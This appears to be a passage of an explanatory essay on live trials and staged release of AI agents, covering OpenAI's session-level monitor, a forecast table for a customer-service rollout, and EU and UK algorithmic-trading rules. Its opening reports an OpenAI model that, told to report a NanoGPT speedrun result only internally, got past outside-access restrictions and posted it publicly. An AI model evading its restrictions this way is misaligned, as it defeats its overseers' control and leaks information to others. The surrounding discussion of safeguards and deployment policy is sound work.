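OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time and can pause the work. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity.

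This replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI chose the tasks from incidents it already knew about, and it gives no rates. The weeks after OpenAI restored limited access are more informative. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time, though this too was a small trial.

One of the incidents occurred in a test and later affected other tests. OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a method that significantly improved the result. It was instructed to report this only on an internal channel, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted the result on the contest's public site.

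OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, and they lowered the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the posted method and built on it while the company Prime Intellect was testing the model on the same contest.

Opus 4.7's score therefore depends partly on its own ability and partly on the method OpenAI's model had published. A model tested before that method was published faced a harder version of the task, so the two scores aren't comparable. We can't tell from the step counts alone how much the borrowed method contributed, because each new record also adds new ideas.

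Any test in which the agent can write to the outside world is a live trial, even if its designers didn't intend it to be. One posting was enough here because everyone in the contest reads the same page. Testers who want comparable scores could give every model a saved copy of the public pages from the same date, but that test wouldn't show what a model does with new material.

### Staged release as a series of measurements

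Developers often release an agent to a few users first and then to more, mainly to limit the damage if something goes wrong. They can also use these stages to measure the response function if they choose the number of users at each stage to reveal the function's shape, write a forecast for each stage before it starts, and decide in advance what would stop the release.

A plan for the customer-service agent might look like this.

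| Conversations a day | Forecast of cases passed to staff | Forecast of lasting backlog | Stop if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | none | staff receive more than 12 cases in a day |
| 400 | 20 | none | staff receive more than 34 cases in a day |
| 700 | 35 | none | a backlog lasts three days |
| 1,000 | 50 | grows by 10 a day | don't start without more staff |

Suppose the first stage goes as forecast, but in the second the staff receive an average of 28 cases a day instead of 20. Everyone still gets an answer the same day, so a developer without a written forecast might see nothing wrong. But the share of conversations passed to staff has risen from 5% to 7%. Perhaps the new customers have harder problems, or people who got a bad answer are coming back. At 7%, the staff reach their limit at about 570 conversations a day, so in the third stage the backlog would grow by 9 cases a day.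 The developer can find the cause or hire staff before starting that stage.

Fixed forecasts also keep the developer from explaining away a bad result, which is why OpenAI registers its replay forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Stopping rules need similar care, because people who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one. If a developer checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

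Developers have to count all copies of the agent at each stage, including those that other companies run. Each stage also has to last long enough for people to react, which no practical plan allows. Returns on published stock-market signals began to decline further only in the third year after publication, and few developers will wait that long between stages.

### Rules for trading algorithms and AI in finance

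EU law already requires trading firms to limit a new algorithm's footprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), now known as Delegated Regulation 2017/589, first obliges them to test in an environment separate from live trading whether the algorithm behaves as intended, avoids contributing to disorderly markets and keeps working under stress. Before deployment, they must then set limits on

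- the number of financial instruments it trades,
- the price, value and number of its orders,
- the positions it can build up,
- the number of trading venues it uses.

According to the regulation's preamble, these limits should be cautious, and the firm should monitor the algorithm more closely than usual, even if it has already worked well on another venue. But the article on deployment contains no numbers, and it doesn't require firms to raise the limits in steps or write down forecasts. Each firm also limits only its own orders, so the rule doesn't cap the combined orders of several firms running the same agent.

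The regulation is still the basis for supervision in 2026. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a non-binding briefing to help national authorities apply the rules on algorithmic trading, including to firms that use AI. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary of the briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, says that firms should consider whether small changes to an algorithm add up to enough to require new tests. This is sensible advice for agents that developers update every few weeks, since a series of small updates may produce an agent very different from the one the firm tested.

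*Controlled deployment of algorithms* (2020) sets the same four limits in UK law. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, checked how ten trading firms were following these rules. It found that the firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, and the FCA praised the use of small pilot trades in the live market. At some firms, however, the simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market scenarios. Pilot trades can't make up for that, because they show whether an algorithm functions but not what happens when it trades at full size in a crisis.

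The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, in which financial firms try out AI systems in real-world conditions with the regulator's support, according to Towers (2026), an FCA department head. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) lists the questions that companies and other organizations hoped to answer through the program. One was whether models that perform well in the lab also perform well with real customers. Some respondents also wanted to know how AI models affect financial markets as a whole, but a trial at one bank can't show that.

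The first group, which included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined in October 2025. According to the FCA (2026), eight more firms, including Barclays and UBS, began testing uses such as making payments through AI agents and detecting money laundering in April 2026. In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) set out examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the program. The evaluation report, due in the first quarter of 2027, could show how well the firms' earlier tests predicted live results.

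### Harms that a small trial can't risk

One objection to small live trials is that some harms are unacceptable even once. A small trial limits the damage only if the damage grows with the scale of the deployment. Price impact does, but a leaked secret does the same harm whether one copy of the agent leaks it or a thousand do. OpenAI could close the public submission, but it couldn't make the other participants forget it. OpenAI warns that failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

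A trial without incidents is also weak evidence about rare harms. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks safely, a developer can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about 1 in 1,000. After release, an agent that handles a million tasks a month could still cause up to about 1,000 harmful incidents in that time.

A small live trial makes sense when the possible harms grow with scale and people can reverse them, as with bad prices or long queues. If the developer skips the trial and releases the agent anyway, the first live test happens at full scale. This argument doesn't justify a trial when one copy of the agent could cause severe, irreversible harm, because the developer can choose not to give the agent the power to cause it. The evidence then has to come from sandbox tests and an understanding of how the harm could arise, and if that evidence is too weak, the developer should withhold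 the power.

One compromise is to let the agent work on real requests but not act on them alone. A bank, for example, could have it propose payments and have employees approve or reject each one. The bank would learn, at little risk, which payments the agent would make for real customers, but not how fraudsters would change their requests once they discovered that no employee was checking.
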